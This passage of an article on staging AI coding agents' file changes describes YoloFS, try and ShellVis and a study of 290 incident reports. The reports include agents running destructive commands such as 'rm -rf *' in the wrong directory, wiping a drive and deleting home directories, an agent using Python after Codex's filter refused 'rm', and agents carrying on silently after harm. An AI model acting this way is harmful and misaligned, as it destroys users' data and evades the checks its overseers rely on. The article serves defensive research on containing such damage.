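3. `rm` asks the system to delete `a.log`. OverlayFS leaves the real file alone and puts a marker, called a whiteout, under that name in the upper layer.
4. The same happens for `b.log`. The combined view now contains neither file, so a later `ls` shows only `notes.txt` and `old`.
5. The harness reads the upper layer, finds two whiteouts and shows the reviewer two deletions.
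6. If the reviewer accepts, the harness deletes the two real files. If not, it discards the upper layer.

Nobody has to reproduce the shell's options, locale or current directory, because the shell that expands the pattern is the one that runs the command. Commands that were hard to predict earlier become easy to review:

| Command in the example directory | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| `rm *` with `dotglob` on | `a.log`, `b.log`, `notes.txt`, `.env` and `.cache.log` deleted |
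| `mv *.log` | `a.log` gone and the contents of `b.log` replaced |
| `touch c.log; rm *.log` | two deletions, because `c.log` came and went inside the upper layer |
| `rm $(ls *.tmp)` with `nullglob` on | `a.log`, `b.log` and `notes.txt` deleted |

### What went wrong in 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a staging system for agents, after studying 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

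Of the incidents and attacks, 44% involved writing to files, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. The harm reached outside the project in 42% of cases. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known.

Several of the causes concern checks and approvals, and one report can have more than one cause:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
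| Shell commands got around the rules for the harness's own file tools | 77 |
| A filter judged a command's text and missed its effect | 52 |
| A sandbox blocked legitimate work or left valuable files exposed | 41 |
| The approval prompt didn't make the effect clear | 31 |

In one of the 52 filter failures, Codex refused to run `rm`, and the agent used Python instead.

At least two of the 290 reports involve wildcards. In one, a user interrupted Claude Code, and its shell lost track of the current directory. The agent then ran `rm -rf *` in the project's top directory instead of the subdirectory `Builds/Xcode`. The command would have been the same in either place, but a list of staged deletions would have shown the difference. In another, Cursor ran PowerShell's `Remove-Item` on a path with unescaped brackets, which PowerShell treats as wildcards, and wiped an entire drive.

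A third report's one-line summary gives the command as `rm -rf*`, but Docker's *Coding agent horror stories* attributes the same deletion to an unquoted `~`. People mostly post about agents when something has gone wrong, so we can't tell from these reports how common such accidents are.

Similar accidents continued after the study ended. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases from July 2026 in which GPT-5.6 tried to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary directory and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This mostly happened in full-access mode with no sandbox.

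### How YoloFS holds the changes

YoloFS is a Linux file system that sits on top of the existing one. The harness runs each of the agent's commands with YoloFS as the root directory, so it also handles absolute paths and files outside the project. YoloFS stores the contents of changed files separately, and it keeps a map from each path to its current contents and a journal of every change to that map.

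For `rm *.log`, YoloFS marks `a.log` and `b.log` as absent in the map and adds two deletion records to the journal. The real files don't change. For `mv *.log old`, it records where each file now appears. OverlayFS would copy both logs in full to the upper layer, which is slow if they are large.

By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and gives the agent a summary of what changed. Suppose an agent runs `rm *` when it meant `rm *.log`. The summary shows that `notes.txt` was deleted, and the agent can return to the snapshot from before the command. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in the journal, so the user can inspect them later and the agent can go back to them if returning was a mistake.

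At the end of the session, the user reviews the net changes and commits them, discards them or leaves them staged. The agent can't commit its own changes. In an example session from Zhong and colleagues, the review shows a deleted source directory as one line with the count "47 files". That line is easy to read, but a user who wanted to keep one of those files would have to look further.

Staging can't make an agent forget a password it has read, so YoloFS also controls access to files. The user can give any path one of five policies:

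| Policy | Effect |
|---|---|
| `allow` | permits reading, writing and running files |
| `write-ask` | permits reading and running, asks before writing |
| `read-only` | permits reading and running, refuses writing |
| `ask` | asks before any access |
| `deny` | refuses every access |

A directory's policy covers everything below it unless a more specific one applies. Because the rules apply to paths, it doesn't matter whether a name came from a wildcard. If `.env` has the policy `deny`, `cat *` can't read it even with `dotglob` on.

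When a command needs permission, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access. A pattern such as `~/reports/*.txt` could cause a separate question for every matching file, but according to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, the user can answer with a rule for the whole directory. In the tests, listing file names needs no permission, so an agent can find out which files a pattern matches before it has permission to read them.

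### Eleven commands with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects, each with a routine command that secretly did damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging script deleted the source code. In three projects the damage came from a compiled program whose source the agent couldn't read.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code ran the harmful command in 10 of the 11 projects. In the other, it decompiled the program and asked the user first. With YoloFS, the real files survived in all 11. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it without being told to look for it. One command that was supposed to check code for errors deleted two files. The agent called this unusual for such a tool and went back to the earlier snapshot.

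In the other three projects, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to fit the task. One installation script replaced `config.json` and `.env` with default settings, which the agent considered safe and expected. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. But no users took part in the test, so it doesn't show whether people would have noticed the problem.

A harmful change may be hard to notice in a long session. In one of the 290 reports, an agent copied a folder whose files were empty iCloud placeholders and then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents. In a summary, 110 new files and 110 deletions could easily look like an ordinary move unless file sizes were included.

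A second test used 112 routine tasks, such as copying a file or deleting a directory:

| Harness | Tasks completed | Questions to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS didn't make the agent less capable, and it more than halved the number of questions Claude Code asked. But that number includes only questions that stop the agent from continuing. It leaves out the review before the commit, which is the main work that staging gives the user.

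YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* lists three operations in this test that use wildcards: finding the matching files, reading them and deleting them. The paper's grid of operations and paths implies six tasks for each operation, so 18 of the 112 tasks used a wildcard, and six of those were deletions. Claude Code with YoloFS had a 99% success rate, which means it failed one task in total and completed at least 17 of the 18.

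That is good evidence that staging doesn't interfere with wildcards. It doesn't show that staging catches a pattern that matches too much, because these tasks had no hidden damage. The agents could also have used `find` instead of a shell pattern. In two of the 11 harmful commands, the damage included files described as `*.bak` and `*.h`, but Zhong and colleagues don't say whether the scripts used wildcards to delete them.

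Speed doesn't seem to be an obstacle. In a test that involved building and editing the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as the ordinary file system, except that it took 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

### Try and ShellVis

An earlier research tool, `try`, stages the effects of a single command. The user types `try` in front of a command, and the tool runs the command on an overlay, reports which files changed and offers to commit the changes (Horowitz and Heer, 2026, *ShellVis*). The developers of PaSh, the project that produced the script accelerator PaSh-JIT, built `try`.

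The user's shell parses the line before `try` starts. In `try rm *.log`, it expands the pattern outside the overlay, which normally gives the same names as expanding it inside. In `try touch c.log; rm *.log`, the semicolon ends the command that `try` receives, so `rm *.log` runs on the real files. To stage both commands, the user has to pass them to a shell inside `try`, as in `try bash -c 'touch c.log; rm *.log'`.

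Horowitz and Heer's own tool, ShellVis, is for people writing shell scripts. Each time the user saves the script, ShellVis runs it on two stacked overlays and shows the effect of every command next to its line. Each command writes to the upper overlay, and ShellVis records the changes there and merges them into the lower one before the next command starts. If two commands run at once, ShellVis may attribute a change to the wrong command.

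In the main ShellVis example, a script loops over photos and moves each into a folder named after its year, but the folders don't exist. Later photos from a year therefore overwrite earlier ones, as in the loop that moved logs to a missing `backup` directory. ShellVis shows the overwrite beside the `mv` line without harming the real photos.

Seven experienced shell users tried ShellVis, and all gave its sandboxing the highest score for helpfulness. Before the test, three said they normally put `echo` in front of a dangerous command to see what it would do. `echo rm *.log` prints `rm a.log b.log`, which shows which files match but not what the program would do with them. The study was small, and Horowitz and Heer designed the tasks around the tool's features.

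The prototype is also unsafe with absolute paths, a serious gap that exists because it runs on macOS, where the researchers couldn't make the overlay the root directory. Running `rm *.log` leaves the real files in place, but `rm /Users/ana/project/*.log` deletes them.

### When the real files have changed

The time gap returns when the user accepts the staged changes, and it can be much longer than before. A harness that asks about one command may wait half a minute for an answer, but with YoloFS the user may review a whole session at once, hours after the agent staged its first deletion. If a server rotates its logs every hour, the real `a.log` will be a different file by the end of a two-hour session.

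How much this matters depends on what acceptance does. YoloFS commits the recorded changes. ShellVis has no commit step, so the user runs the finished script again on the real files, and the shell expands every pattern again. The table compares the two for `rm *.log`, after a staged run that deleted `a.log` and `b.log`:

| Change to the real directory before acceptance | Committing the recorded deletions | Running the script again |
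|---|---|---|
| `c.log` appears | leaves `c.log` alone | deletes `c.log` too |
| `b.log` disappears | has only `a.log` left to delete | deletes only `a.log` |
| a different file takes the name `b.log` | deletes the new file | deletes the new file |

Committing is clearly safer when new files appear, because it doesn't use the pattern. It is weakest in the last row's case, where another file has replaced the `b.log` that the agent deleted. Zhong and colleagues describe a commit that removes each path marked as absent, without checking whether the file there is still the one the agent deleted. The agent can't notice the replacement either, because YoloFS still hides the name `b.log` from it.

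Edits have the same problem. If the agent changes `notes.txt` in staging and the user changes the real `notes.txt` in an editor, the commit as described replaces the user's version with the agent's. YoloFS gives concurrent agents separate views of a project, but Zhong and colleagues leave reconciling the agents' changes to other systems.

Horowitz and Heer don't mention `try` making a comparison with the real files either. The gap before committing can be short, since `try` offers to commit when the command ends, but OverlayFS doesn't guarantee how the combined view behaves if another program changes the lower layer while the overlay is in use.

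A staging system could detect most of these conflicts. When the agent first changes a file, the system would record the real file's device, inode, size and modification time, then check them before committing the change. If any differed, it could ask the user what to do, or try to merge the two versions of a text file as Git does. An attacker could still swap a file after the check, as with any deletion by name, but hourly log rotation would no longer cause silent data loss.

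### Effects outside the files

Staging covers only file changes that pass through it. Suppose an agent runs `cat *.log | mail ana@example.com`. The command changes nothing in the project, so the review shows no changes, even though the logs have been sent. Discarding a session doesn't recall a message, reverse a `git push` or restore a record that the agent deleted from a remote database. The overlay also doesn't protect the remote files that `ssh server 'rm *'` deletes.

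Partial staging can also leave local and remote state inconsistent. If an agent uploads a report and then deletes its local copy, discarding the session undoes the deletion but not the upload. Staging also fails when a command deletes files through a service, such as a container service, that was already running outside the overlay, because that service deletes the real files.

YoloFS's permissions help protect secrets because they apply before a program reads a file. They don't control what a program sends once it has read something the user allowed. Horowitz and Heer suggest pausing a script before it makes a network request and showing the request to the user. The user could then allow it, end the run, or type in the expected reply so the rest of the script can continue. Horowitz and Heer haven't built this, and reviewing each request would be tiring for the user if an agent made hundreds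 of them.

### Moving files to the trash instead

A simpler safeguard is to move files to a recoverable place instead of deleting them. On many Linux desktops, `gio trash *.log` moves each match to the trash and records where it came from. If `c.log` appears just before the shell expands the pattern, it goes to the trash too, and the user can restore it. The user doesn't have to approve anything in advance, and there is no commit step where conflicts could arise.

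The trash protects far less than staging. It doesn't save files that `cp *.log` or `truncate` overwrites, and writes caused more of the harm in the 290 reports than deletions did. An agent can also bypass it with `/bin/rm`, `find -delete` or a line of Python. `gio trash *` can also remove more than `rm *` would. In the example directory, `rm *` leaves the directory `old` in place, but `gio trash *` moves it and everything in it to the trash. And if the agent was deleting logs because the disk was full, moving them to the trash on the same disk frees no space.

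Git and file-system snapshots can also recover overwritten files, but both have limits. Git can't restore files it never recorded, which often include `.env`, and an agent can delete the `.git` directory. In one report, Gemini CLI deleted a backup of a project's Git history, which survived only in a snapshot made by the ZFS file system. Rolling a whole file system back to a snapshot may also undo work the user has done since then.

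Staging and the trash would work well together. If a commit moved `a.log` and `b.log` to the trash instead of deleting them, a user who accepted too quickly could still recover them. So could a user whose new `b.log` had taken the old name during the session.
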